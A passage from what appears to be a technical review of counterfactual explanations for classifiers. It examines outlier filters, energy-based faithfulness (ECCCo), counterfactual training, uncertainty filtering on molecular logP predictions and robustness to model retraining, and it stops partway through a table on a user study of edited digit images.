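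The same problem affects comparisons between methods. In *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) compared several methods on samples of 500 people per dataset. On GiveMeSomeCredit, a method based on a variational autoencoder had the best average likelihood, but it produced valid counterfactuals for only six of the 500 people (1.2%). They also compared the other methods on the 254 people for whom all of those methods succeeded.

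Their own method requires a counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median training example, according to a density model. For those 254 people, it returned much more likely counterfactuals than a version that searched without the density model, but their average distance was 11.1 instead of 6.2. This supports Ali's finding that plausible counterfactuals on these data are farther away, even when everyone in the comparison gets one.

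### Flags from a detector used in the filter

The isolation forest flagged 30.0% of the credit counterfactuals that had passed all three filters, even though it was one of those filters. It would have flagged none if the filter and the evaluation had used the same score and threshold. On Adult, it flagged only 0.4%.

Ali explains that the 30.0% reflects "post-hoc evaluation relative to the reference threshold". This suggests the evaluation used a stricter threshold than the filter, but Ali doesn't give either value or explain why the gap is so much larger on the credit data. The paper's formula for the isolation forest filter mistakenly uses the LOF score. This is probably a misprint, because on both datasets the filter reduced isolation forest flags much more than LOF flags.

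The explanation affects how many people have an acceptable counterfactual. If the stricter threshold is the intended one, 147 of the 490 counterfactuals should have failed, and 22% of people would have one that passes, instead of 31.8%.

### Who is left without recourse

On the credit data, the filters reduced the number of people with a counterfactual from 1,423 to 490, so at least 933 people lost theirs. The auditors' results differ on how many of these counterfactuals were implausible. The SVM had flagged only 233 of the original 1,423, so the filters removed at least 700 that it had not flagged. The mixture had flagged 803, so the filters may have removed as few as 130 that it had not flagged.

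Many of these people may have been unusual before the search changed anything. The unfiltered counterfactuals changed the features by only 0.44 standard deviations in total, yet the isolation forest flagged 83.4% of them. Such small changes are unlikely to turn that many ordinary borrowers into outliers. The search couldn't change a person's history, so someone with a rare record of missed payments might fail the filter whatever else the search changed. Ali could have tested this by reporting how often the detectors flagged the original applicants.

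The filters also reject some real people who have the favourable outcome. On Adult, the isolation forest flagged 7.1% of them, the nearest-neighbour score 6.4% and LOF 4.4%. Rejecting everyone flagged by at least one detector would exclude between 7.1% and 17.9% of these people, depending on how much the flags overlap. Both auditors flagged the filtered counterfactuals less often than they flagged these real people, which suggests that the filters favour typical cases over unusual but possible ones.

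A search can fail even when a plausible counterfactual exists. With the isolation forest filter on Adult, searching for 100 generations instead of 10 raised the share of people with a counterfactual only from 48.0% to 49.3%. Relaxing the rules on which features could change raised it to 72.3%, so these rules excluded far more people than a lack of search time did. Ali reports no such test on the credit data, where the filters excluded the most people.

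Given enough time, an exact solver can determine whether a counterfactual that meets the likelihood requirement exists. With the requirement set at the median likelihood, Němeček and colleagues found counterfactuals for 90.6% of people on Adult and 60.0% on GiveMeSomeCredit, and they attribute the failures to their two-minute time limit. When they lowered the requirement to the bottom quartile of the training data, they found one for everyone on both datasets. Their results may be better partly because they removed about 5.5% of the credit records for having extreme values, which may have excluded some of the people for whom counterfactuals are hardest to find.

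Khouna and colleagues warn that inexact searches can also give some people near-minimal changes and others much more burdensome ones. The average burden hides this disparity and leaves out anyone for whom the search found nothing.

Whether the filters took recourse away from these people depends partly on how recourse is defined. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) treats plausibility as desirable but not as part of the definition, so under that definition a person whose only option is implausible still has recourse. Parmentier and Vidal argue that a misleading target doesn't help people reach their goal and may cause them further losses.

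## Whether an implausible counterfactual should be hidden

A search may work correctly and still return an implausible counterfactual because the model is at fault. The outlier filters in the previous section treat such a result as a failed search. The bank's income model would approve an applicant at (50, 3), and explanations that show only realistic applicants will never reveal this.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make this objection to methods that rely on an outside model of the data in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on MNIST digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The Wachter search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The method of Schut and colleagues, run here on a single network, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches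 the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), returned an image that looked much more like a 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

The third image is realistic because of the VAE, but a user who sees only that image may credit the classifier. Altmeyer warns in *ECCCos from the Black Box* that a narrow focus on plausibility can make even a highly vulnerable model seem to have learned plausible representations of the data.

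Plausibility depends on the true distribution of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is likely under $p_\theta(x'\mid y')$, the distribution that the model with weights $\theta$ has learned for that class. Their method, ECCCo, prioritizes faithfulness, so its counterfactuals should look realistic only if the model has learned a realistic version of the target class.

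### Getting a distribution out of a classifier

An ordinary classifier outputs labels and has no explicit distribution over inputs. ECCCo derives one from the raw scores. It defines the energy of an input as

$$E_\theta(x\mid y')=-f_{y'}(x),$$

where $f_{y'}$ is the raw score for the target class, and treats inputs with low energy as likely. To draw a sample, it starts from a random input and repeats

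$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\phi}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y')+\sigma r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is random noise. Each step raises the target class's score, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending at the same point. Altmeyer and colleagues took 500 steps with $\phi=2$ and $\sigma=0.01$.

They use these samples only to evaluate counterfactuals. The search itself minimises

$$\ell(x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

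The first two terms are a classification loss and the distance from the original input, as in the Wachter search. The energy term pushes up the raw score for the target class. A cross-entropy loss does this too, but its effect fades as the target probability approaches 1, while the energy term keeps pushing the score up.

The last term, $\Omega$, penalises large conformal label sets. A gradient search can't use a whole-number set size, so ECCCo gives each label a weight between 0 and 1 for how clearly it belongs in the set. The penalty is the amount by which the sum of the weights exceeds a constant, such as 1. With that constant, two labels with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a penalty of 0.7, and a set with one label would give no penalty.

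The resulting counterfactual is scored on implausibility and unfaithfulness, and lower is better for both. Implausibility is its average distance to a sample of real training examples of the target class. Unfaithfulness is its average distance to the examples generated from the model. For images, a measure of structural dissimilarity replaces straight-line distance.

An implausibility score based on average distance is lower, and so better, in the middle of a class than at its edges, even if the middle contains no data. Suppose past applicants lie at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10), and those from (5, 5) upwards were approved. The real approved applicant at (5, 5) has an implausibility of 3.54, while the point (8, 6), which resembles no past applicant, has an implausibility of only 2.70.

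### Same decisions, different energy

The bank's income model shows a problem with the energy as well. Suppose its raw score for "repays" is income minus 5 and the score for "defaults" is always 0. The energy for "repays" then falls without limit as income rises. With the settings above, each sampling step adds about 1 to income, so after 500 steps the samples' incomes are about 500 higher than at the start, while their savings have hardly changed. By this measure, a very faithful counterfactual is an applicant with an enormous income and arbitrary savings.

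That fairly describes a model that ignores savings, but the number 500 comes from the sampler. Altmeyer and colleagues note that ECCCo itself can overshoot if the energy isn't properly regularised.

The energy also depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which never affects the bank's decisions. Subtracting $(\text{income}-\text{savings})^2$ from both raw scores leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. Before the subtraction, (5, 3) and (5, 5) have the same energy for "repays". Afterwards, the energy of (5, 3) is 4 higher than that of (5, 5), so the energy term favours (5, 5), where there are real applicants. Two models can therefore make identical predictions for every input and still have different faithful counterfactuals.

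Ordinary cross-entropy training does not determine this shared part of the scores, but joint energy model training does, because it also lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of generated ones. The claim that the energy shows what a model has learned about the data is therefore much more convincing for joint energy models than for ordinary classifiers.

### Ordinary and energy-trained models

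Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on three synthetic, three tabular and two image datasets. They used ordinary networks, joint energy models, and ensembles of five of each, and also a convolutional network for the images. The table gives the average implausibility on two of the tabular datasets.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary network | Ordinary ensemble | Energy model | Energy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
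| California Housing, ECCCo | 2.31 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| California Housing, Wachter search | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| California Housing, REVISE | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit, ECCCo | 1.69 | 2.16 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit, Wachter search | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit, REVISE | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On California Housing, replacing the ordinary network with an energy model cut the implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals by two thirds but hardly changed that of REVISE's. Someone who saw only REVISE's counterfactuals could not tell the two models apart, which is the core of the objection to using outside models to generate counterfactuals.

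Combining ordinary networks in an ensemble did much less. It helped slightly on California Housing and made ECCCo's counterfactuals less plausible on GiveMeSomeCredit.

The pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On MNIST, the implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals was 0.42 for the ordinary network and 0.46 for the energy model, which was also less accurate (84% against 95%). On German Credit, it was 4.63 for an ordinary network and 5.07 for a single energy model, but none of the classifiers there was much better than chance.

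A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the main directions in which the training data vary. On MNIST, the implausibility of its counterfactuals was 0.30 or 0.31 for all five kinds of model. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations. The ECCCo+ results on MNIST don't support that, because the plausibility seems to come from restricting the search, much as it comes from the VAE in REVISE.

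The unfaithfulness scores also give the objection only limited support. On GiveMeSomeCredit, REVISE's counterfactuals were closer to the model's own samples than ECCCo's for three of the four models. With the energy ensemble, for example, REVISE scored 1.05 and ECCCo scored 1.29. These averages include the 31% to 40% of REVISE's counterfactuals that failed to reach the target class. For the ordinary network on California Housing, all the main methods scored between 3.8 and 4.0, so the measure barely separated them. An outside model can hide the difference between a good model and a bad one, but these results don't show that it makes each counterfactual much less faithful.

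### The complaint about the conformal term

Bilkhoo and colleagues object that ECCCo's set-size penalty doesn't account for exchangeability, so a small label set at a counterfactual comes with no coverage guarantee. They add that a penalty can't ensure that the final set has only one label.

Both points are correct, but they concern ECCCo's conformal term, which has little effect. Removing it changed average implausibility and unfaithfulness by at most 0.01 for every model on California Housing and GiveMeSomeCredit. Altmeyer and colleagues nevertheless say the term is important for faithfulness.

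Bilkhoo and colleagues also found that ECCCo often failed to reach the target class on German Credit. They report its validity as 79% in their discussion but as 84% in the caption to their detailed results. The caption also lists 78.5% for the single-network version of Schut and colleagues' method, so the 79% may belong to that method instead. In ECCCo's original experiments on German Credit, which used different networks and settings, validity was between 95% and 100%.

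Their low plausibility score for ECCCo on California Housing calls for similar caution. They used an ordinary network, for which ECCCo isn't guaranteed to give plausible results. Their two measures also disagree. ECCCo scored far worse than the Wachter search on the local outlier factor, but the average distance to the closest tenth of the target class was 0.20 for both.

### Changing the model instead

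If an implausible counterfactual is a true report of a poor model, the obvious remedy is to improve the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by generating counterfactuals during training and teaching the model to score them lower than real examples. For an input $x$ with label $y$, a counterfactual $x'$ for the class $y'$, and a real example $x^+$ of that class, the training objective is roughly

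$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y')-E_\theta(x'\mid y')\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y')^2+E_\theta(x'\mid y')^2\bigr].$$

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss.
- The second lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects increasingly cancel out.
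- The third trains the model to keep the original label for $x_{\text{adv}}$, an early step of the same search at which no feature has yet changed by more than a small amount. This is a form of adversarial training, and it reuses inputs that the search has already produced.
- The fourth keeps the energies small. Without it, the model could lower the second term forever by making its raw scores more extreme.

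In the loan example, the income model's counterfactual for (3, 3) is (5, 3). Suppose the real example is the approved applicant at (7, 7), who has 2 more units of income and 4 more of savings than that counterfactual. For a linear model, the second term then adds twice as much weight to savings as to income. If training continues until income and savings have equal weight, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is (5, 5), a real approved applicant. The model still fits the past applicants as well as before, and its counterfactual is now plausible as well as faithful.

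The method can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. Before computing the second term, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real example, so the model has to separate them by other features. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to the protected feature. With neural networks, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0 on a dataset of credit card defaults but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on GiveMeSomeCredit.

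The main experiments compared an ordinary network with one trained this way, and generated the counterfactuals with a version of ECCCo without the conformal term. The table shows how much implausibility fell on two measures. The first is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the target class. The second compares the distribution of the counterfactuals with that of the real examples, and is zero only if the two are identical.

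| Dataset | Fall in average distance | Fall in distribution gap | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 11% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 6% | −70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The falls in average distance look small partly because real examples of a class lie some distance from one another, so even a perfect counterfactual would score well above zero. The negative figure for MNIST has a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it provides almost no information.

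The evidence of improvement is clearest on California Housing, because every search succeeded both before and after the training. On Adult and the credit card data, about 30% of the searches no longer reached the target class. The plausibility figures cover only the searches that did, so some of the apparent improvement may come from losing the hardest cases, as it did with the outlier filters. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training is supposed to remove implausible solutions that are easy to reach, and that longer searches would find more of the remaining ones.

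The new models were also much harder to fool. When the researchers attacked the models by changing each feature by up to 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to almost zero in some cases, while the new models stayed fairly accurate. On unaltered test data, the new models were about as accurate as the ordinary network except on GiveMeSomeCredit, where they were substantially less accurate. The researchers suggest that meaningless associations inflated the ordinary network's accuracy there, since it collapsed quickly under attack. But those associations predicted the labels of real borrowers who were not in the training data, so they may be fragile without being meaningless. A lender would have to weigh the lost accuracy against the better counterfactuals.

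Training with REVISE's counterfactuals instead of ECCCo's generally helped less and was more likely to make implausibility worse. This is perhaps the best evidence for the original objection. A counterfactual that an outside model has already made realistic contains less information about what the classifier got wrong, so training has less to correct.

### What the auditor and the applicant each need

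Until someone improves the model, an applicant has to deal with the one the bank uses. She needs advice that gets her the loan and leaves her able to repay it. A counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to the model and still leave her unable to repay. For the ordinary network on California Housing, ECCCo's counterfactuals were about twice as implausible as those of the Wachter search and changed the features five times as much, so they would be worse advice on both counts. *Counterfactual Training* accepts that applicants who follow recourse advice should end up with profiles like those of people who repaid their loans.

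A realistic counterfactual can also be accurate about the bank's decision. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her at (5, 5), that is true of the income model, and the repayment records of real applicants like that support the prediction. The advice would also work if the bank switched to the model that averages income and savings. But it conceals that savings had no influence on the decision, and to follow it she would have to save two units that the current model doesn't require.

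An auditor, such as a regulator or the bank's own risk team, by contrast, needs to see the implausible counterfactual. The approval at (50, 3) is evidence that the model ignores savings, and it matters even if no applicant has ever had those values, because recourse and deliberate gaming can both lead people to such points. If a filter discards the counterfactual without keeping a record, the auditor loses that evidence.

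An implausible counterfactual shows the auditor that the model makes favourable predictions where it has no data, but the model may still predict well for the people it is usually used on. On California Housing, ECCCo's counterfactuals were three times as implausible for the ordinary network as for the energy model, yet the ordinary network was slightly more accurate, at 88% against 86%.

If the applicant contests the refusal, she, like the auditor, has good reason to know that raising her income alone would have reversed it. The bank could show her (5, 3), provided it makes clear that this describes the model and isn't a plan to follow. If every valid counterfactual is implausible, the bank has no well-supported advice to give her, but an auditor can still learn from the ones the bank rejected.

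## Checking uncertain counterfactuals against true labels and retrained models

Advice to an applicant is sound if the bank's model predicts the counterfactual's label correctly and still makes the same prediction when she applies again. Most of the scores in earlier sections test neither condition, because they compare one proxy with another, such as an uncertainty estimate with a distance to the training data. Testing the first condition requires the counterfactual's true label, which few generated inputs have, and testing the second requires a retrained model.

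### Molecules that a formula can label

Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2026), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction Through Uncertainty Quantification*, chose a task in which every counterfactual has a true label. Their networks predict a molecule's logP, a measure of how readily it dissolves in oil compared with water, from its atoms and bonds. RDKit, a chemistry program, calculates logP by adding up contributions from the atoms, so it can label any valid molecule, including ones that nobody has made. The researchers used about 11,000 small molecules labeled this way. The labels may differ from laboratory measurements, but they are a fair standard for the networks' errors because the networks' only task was to reproduce RDKit's formula.

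They generated counterfactuals in three steps:

1. Make every molecule that differs from the original by one edit. An edit adds, removes or replaces an atom or a bond, and each atom must keep a permitted number of bonds.
2. Predict the logP of each new molecule.
3. Keep the ten molecules whose predictions differ most from the original's, in either direction.

Counterfactual truthfulness is whether the predicted change matches a real one. Write $y$ for the original molecule's true value, $\hat y$ for its predicted value, and $y'$ and $\hat y'$ for the counterfactual's. The errors are $\varepsilon=|y-\hat y|$ and $\varepsilon'=|y'-\hat y'|$. The counterfactual is truthful if the intervals $y\pm\varepsilon$ and $y'\pm\varepsilon'$ don't overlap, which means that

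$$|y'-y|>\varepsilon+\varepsilon'.$$

The real change therefore has to be larger than the two errors combined. Suppose a molecule has a true value of 2.0 and a predicted value of 2.1, and its counterfactual has a true value of 3.0. If the network predicts 3.5 for the counterfactual, the errors add up to 0.6, which is less than the real change of 1.0, so the counterfactual is truthful. If it predicts 4.0, the errors add up to 1.1, which is more than the real change, so the counterfactual isn't truthful.

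For a truthful counterfactual, the predicted change is always in the right direction, but its size can be anywhere between zero and twice that of the real change. The definition is also easier to satisfy when the real change is large, and the third step favours large changes.

### Which estimates found the errors

Teufel and colleagues wanted to discard counterfactuals with large errors without looking at the true values. They compared several uncertainty estimates for this:

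- An ensemble of three networks, each trained on a random resample of the data. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty.
- Mean-variance estimation, in which one network has an extra output that predicts the variance of its own error.
- A combination that trains three mean-variance networks and averages the two kinds of estimate.
- SWAG, which saves a network's weights over the last 25 rounds of training, fits a distribution to them and draws 50 networks from it.
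- The distance to the nearest training molecule. They call this a trust score, although it has no ratio.

The paper scores an uncertainty estimate by discarding all predictions above an uncertainty threshold, recording the fraction by which the average error falls, and averaging that fraction over all thresholds. Random uncertainty values score about 0. The paper gives 0.5 as the score for a perfect correlation between uncertainty and error, but a score can be higher if a few predictions account for most of the error.

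On ordinary test molecules, the two distance measures did worst, scoring 0.13 and 0.17, and SWAG scored 0.21. Delaney and colleagues had recommended the trust score for images, but Teufel and colleagues suspect that no suitable distance exists for molecular graphs. They also tested the other three estimates outside the training distribution. One test used molecules whose core structures were missing from the training data, and the other used molecules with the most extreme 10% of logP values, which were also missing from it.

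| Estimate | Ordinary molecules | New core structures | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Mean-variance | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Combination | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

On new structures, the mean-variance score halved, while the ensemble score hardly changed. This makes sense because the predicted variance is itself a network output, which can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

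On extreme values, the correlation between the combination's uncertainty and its errors was almost the same as on ordinary molecules (0.66 against 0.64), so a few very large errors probably explain much of the rise in scores. The researchers had calibrated the uncertainty estimates on ordinary molecules, and on extreme values the estimates no longer matched the size of the errors. The estimates could still rank predictions, but a user could not read them as expected errors.

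The combination's lead on ordinary molecules may be due to chance, because the three estimates scored between 0.26 and 0.28 when the researchers trained the same kind of network again for the counterfactual experiment.

For eight properties from other chemistry datasets, the combination scored between 0.10 and 0.45. The lowest score was for a property with noisy laboratory labels, and the highest was for one calculated by simulation.

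### What the filter gained and what it cost

To filter the counterfactuals, Teufel and colleagues set the threshold to keep the 20% of test molecules with the lowest uncertainty, then discarded every counterfactual above it. The gains below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Estimate | Truthful before filtering | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 95% | 0 ± 5 |
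| Mean-variance | 77% | 9 ± 5 |
| Ensemble | 94% | 4 ± 5 |
| Combination | 95% | 5 ± 2 |

The ensemble's gain is no larger than the change a random filter typically produces in a single run. The combination's gain is more consistent, but it had little room to improve.

Mean-variance estimation gained the most from filtering because it started lowest. It probably started lowest because its network predicted logP slightly less accurately. Even after filtering, only 86% of its counterfactuals were truthful, a smaller share than the other networks achieved without a filter. A more accurate predictor improved truthfulness more than the filter did, and it did so without discarding any counterfactuals.

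With the combination, truthfulness reached 100% when about 5% of the counterfactuals were left. To remove the 5 untruthful ones in every 100, the filter had also discarded 90 truthful ones. Each molecule started with ten counterfactuals and kept an average of 0.5, so at least half the molecules had none left. The outlier filters on credit data similarly left many people without recourse.

The filter sometimes makes mistakes. For benzoic acid, it correctly removed a counterfactual with a rare bond between nitrogen and oxygen, but kept one with an equally unusual arrangement of oxygen atoms, for which the prediction was far off. For aspirin, it removed the four counterfactuals with the largest predicted changes, including one for which the network's prediction was very accurate.

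All these truthfulness figures come from networks trained on a random split of the data. For new core structures and extreme values, the researchers measured only prediction errors, so how filtering affects truthfulness in those cases is unknown. A formula that a network can learn almost perfectly is also an easy case. A bank's model makes many more mistakes, so a filter would have more to remove.

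### When the original input is the outlier

The molecular filter is based on the uncertainty of the counterfactual, whereas Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the uncertainty of the input being explained. If its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, they give no ordinary explanation and report that the model lacks data for such an input. Otherwise, they offer a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high, because an example of another class is then likely to be close, and list the features that mattered most to the prediction if it is low.

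Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty uses the seven nearest training examples. Each neighbour gives some weight to its own class, and gives less if it is farther away. The remaining weight goes to the set of all classes, meaning that the label could be anything. If $m(A)$ is the weight on a set $A$ of classes, the uncertainty is

$$\sum_A m(A)\log_2|A|.$$

Weight on a single class adds nothing to the measure. For an image far from every training digit, nearly all the weight falls on the set of all ten digits, which gives about 3.3 bits. The measure therefore stays high far from the data, where a trust score would approach 1.

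Zhu and colleagues plotted the share of explanations rejected at each threshold for two datasets. On Glass, which contains chemical measurements of 214 pieces of glass, the explanations were lists of important features. The most uncertain test sample was an outlier on the two features ranked highest in its explanation, barium content and refractive index. On MNIST, each explanation was a counterfactual, defined as the nearest training image with a different label. The researchers trained the network on only 2,000 images to keep it from performing too well. The counterfactual for the most uncertain test image gave the user no useful information, and the researchers concluded that no reliable counterfactual exists for an out-of-distribution input.

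The curves can help someone decide how many explanations to reject, but they do not show that the rejected ones were worse. A lower threshold always rejects at least as many explanations as a higher one, regardless of what the uncertainty score measures. The evidence that rejection helps comes from one extreme case in each dataset. The test images have true labels, so the researchers could have checked whether the network misclassified the images with rejected explanations more often than the rest.

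The conclusion about OOD inputs is still reasonable. Suppose the bank from the loan example refuses someone with an income of 3 and savings of 50, and she asks why. Raising her income to 5 would reverse the decision, but (5, 50) is as far from the data as she is. The nearest approved applicant in the bank's records is at (10, 10). A method that returns real examples would return that applicant, and to match him she would have to earn 7 more and get rid of 40 units of savings. It would be more honest to tell her that the model's training data includes nobody like her.

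Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, instead explain what makes such an input unusual. They change the input in two steps until it resembles the training data. One step changes the features that don't help tell the classes apart, and the other changes those that do. For a classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles, a purple hexagon might become a blue hexagon and then a blue circle. A large change in one step shows which kind of feature made the input unusual. For the woman with large savings, such an explanation could show that her savings are unusually large for her income, but it wouldn't be advice on getting a loan.

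### A guarantee for small updates

A bank may update its model between giving advice and receiving the new application. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, search for counterfactuals that will remain valid after such an update. They use a Bayesian neural network as the classifier and favour counterfactuals whose target probability, over the distribution of the network's weights, has a mean of at least $1-\delta$ (set to 0.95) and a variance of at most $\epsilon$ (set to 0.01). A variational autoencoder helps keep the counterfactuals close to the data.

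After an update, the weights have a new distribution. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, a standard measure of how much it has changed, then the new target probability satisfies

$$p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')\ge(1-\delta)-2\sqrt{D/2}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the probability is guaranteed to stay at 0.5 or above if $D$ is at most 0.101. The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary, because the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Without that factor, the guarantee holds for $D$ up to 0.405.

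Even the larger limit permits only tiny updates, because $D$ adds up the changes in all the weights. The network for the breast cancer data has about 4,100 weights and biases. If the average of each one moved by the same fraction of its standard deviation, that fraction could be at most 0.7% under the published bound. If retraining from scratch moved each average by a full standard deviation, $D$ would be about 2,065 and the guaranteed probability would be far below zero, so the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing.

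Duell and Fan kept their updates very small. They trained a network on 95% of the breast cancer data, then added the rest one percentage point at a time, adjusting only the final layer with a learning rate of 0.00001. Over the five updates, the counterfactual's target probability stayed between 0.997 and 1.000, and the bound guaranteed at least 0.968 each time. They acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only if the learning rate is small enough.

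This confirms that the bound holds for small updates but doesn't show what share of counterfactuals would remain valid after ordinary retraining. The validity figures in their main comparison, such as 98.2% on MNIST, are for the original model. They leave data that change over time to future work.

### Validity on separately trained models

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) do report that share in *AVCG*. AVCG trains a separate network to generate counterfactuals that many plausible versions of the classifier put in the target class. Once trained, the network produces a counterfactual in about a millisecond.

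The plausible versions all come from one classifier with different units switched off. One form of AVCG draws them at random throughout training, as in Monte Carlo dropout. The other starts from a fixed collection and keeps only those whose error on held-out data is within a set tolerance of the best. The versions it keeps form a Rashomon set, which is a set of models that perform about equally well.

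The guarantee for the Rashomon set uses the average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the target probability across the set. By Chebyshev's inequality, a new model drawn from the same set gives a probability above $\mu-\beta$ with a chance of at least

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

Duell and colleagues give an example with an average of 0.95 and a variance of 0.002. With $\beta=0.45$, the counterfactual has at least a 99% chance of keeping a target probability above 0.5. The guarantee holds only if the retrained model behaves like a random draw from the set.

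They tested the counterfactuals on five separately trained networks for each dataset. The table shows the average percentage of counterfactuals that those networks classified as the target class. The strict set has a tolerance of 0 and the wide set 0.8.

| Dataset | AVCG, random dropout | AVCG, strict set | AVCG, wide set | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
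| Breast cancer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Heart disease | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spam emails | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| MNIST | 89 | 48 | 82 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 32 | 51 | 12 |

AVCG outperformed Schut and colleagues' method on five of the six datasets and did about as well on the other. However, only 48% of its MNIST counterfactuals and 32% of its CIFAR-10 counterfactuals were valid on separately trained networks, although every version in the strict set put them in the target class. AVCG's assumption failed on these images, evidently because different versions of one trained network are a poor substitute for networks trained from scratch.

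The strict set may have contained only one version of the model on the image datasets. The other methods' scores have exactly the spread that a single yes-or-no answer per counterfactual would produce. The wide set did much better, which suggests that variety among the models matters more than how closely each one matches the best one.

AVCG may have scored perfectly on tabular data because it gave nearly everyone with the same target class the same counterfactual. On Adult, the counterfactuals' average distance to real members of the target class had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, compared with 3.2 for Schut and colleagues' method. Adding a little noise to the original input also had no measurable effect on the counterfactual. A typical, confidently classified member of the class would remain valid under almost any retrained model, but it wouldn't show people the smallest change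 they need. The paper's measures don't include distance from the original input, so they can't rule out this explanation.

### When similar models share an error

Neither Duell and Fan nor Duell and colleagues compare their counterfactuals with true labels. A counterfactual may remain valid after retraining because the old and new models learned from data with the same gap. The bank could retrain its income model on the same applicants many times, and every version would approve (50, 3), whether people with those values repay or default.

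A true counterfactual can also fail the test. The real applicant at (5, 5) was approved, but the income model gives exactly 0.5 there, so a slight shift in the boundary would make the model refuse someone with the same values.

In the molecular experiments, each ensemble consisted of three separately trained networks, so its spread shows how much a prediction changes with retraining. The correlation between that spread and the true error was 0.51 on ordinary molecules, 0.45 on new core structures and 0.62 on extreme values. Agreement between the networks is therefore some evidence that a prediction is correct, but even on extreme values the spread accounts for less than 40% of the variation in the errors.

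The benzoic acid counterfactual that the filter wrongly kept looks like an error shared by all three networks. It passed because the combined uncertainty was low, which requires the networks to agree closely, yet their prediction was far from the true value. Retraining on similar data would probably have produced the same mistake. One could test this directly with the logP data by retraining the networks, seeing which predicted changes persist, and checking how many of those are truthful.

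## What people make of plausible counterfactuals

A counterfactual that is truthful and stays valid after retraining still has to be useful to the person who receives it. In their 2021 paper on digits, Delaney and colleagues called for user tests of what people consider out-of-distribution and which computed score best matches their judgment. Two 2022 studies seem to disagree about whether people benefit from plausible counterfactuals. In one, people correcting misclassified drawings made large changes that moved the drawings towards typical members of the right class. In the other, people learning about an unfamiliar system did better with counterfactuals that made the smallest possible changes than with examples from the training data.

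### Correcting a misread drawing

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. As in the 2021 paper, the images were digits that a classifier had misclassified, and the researchers picked 50 at random. The 42 participants, all computer science students, saw each image with its wrong and right labels, such as a 5 that the classifier had labelled a 3. They could draw or erase pixels to help the classifier label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest changes needed.

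The researchers then ran four search methods on the same images. Three (the Wachter search, Proto-CF and CEM, which also uses an autoencoder) changed the images much less than people did. Students told to make minimal edits changed the images less than the other students did, but still more than these three methods. The fourth, the VAE-based method REVISE, made changes about as large as people's in straight-line distance.

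The researchers compared the edited images with prototypes of the correct class. Their similarity measure, Grad-Cos, compares the directions in which two images would change the network's weights during training. By this measure, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any method's were. A pilot with five people and 30 doodles that the network had misclassified gave the same result. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while three of the methods changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly and REVISE found no counterfactual.

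The uncertainty and outlier scores for the digits rank the sources differently. Higher is better for the dropout mean and this study's rescaled local outlier factor (LOF), and lower is better for the other two.

| Source | Dropout mean | Dropout spread | IM1 | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Proto-CF | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Wachter search | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
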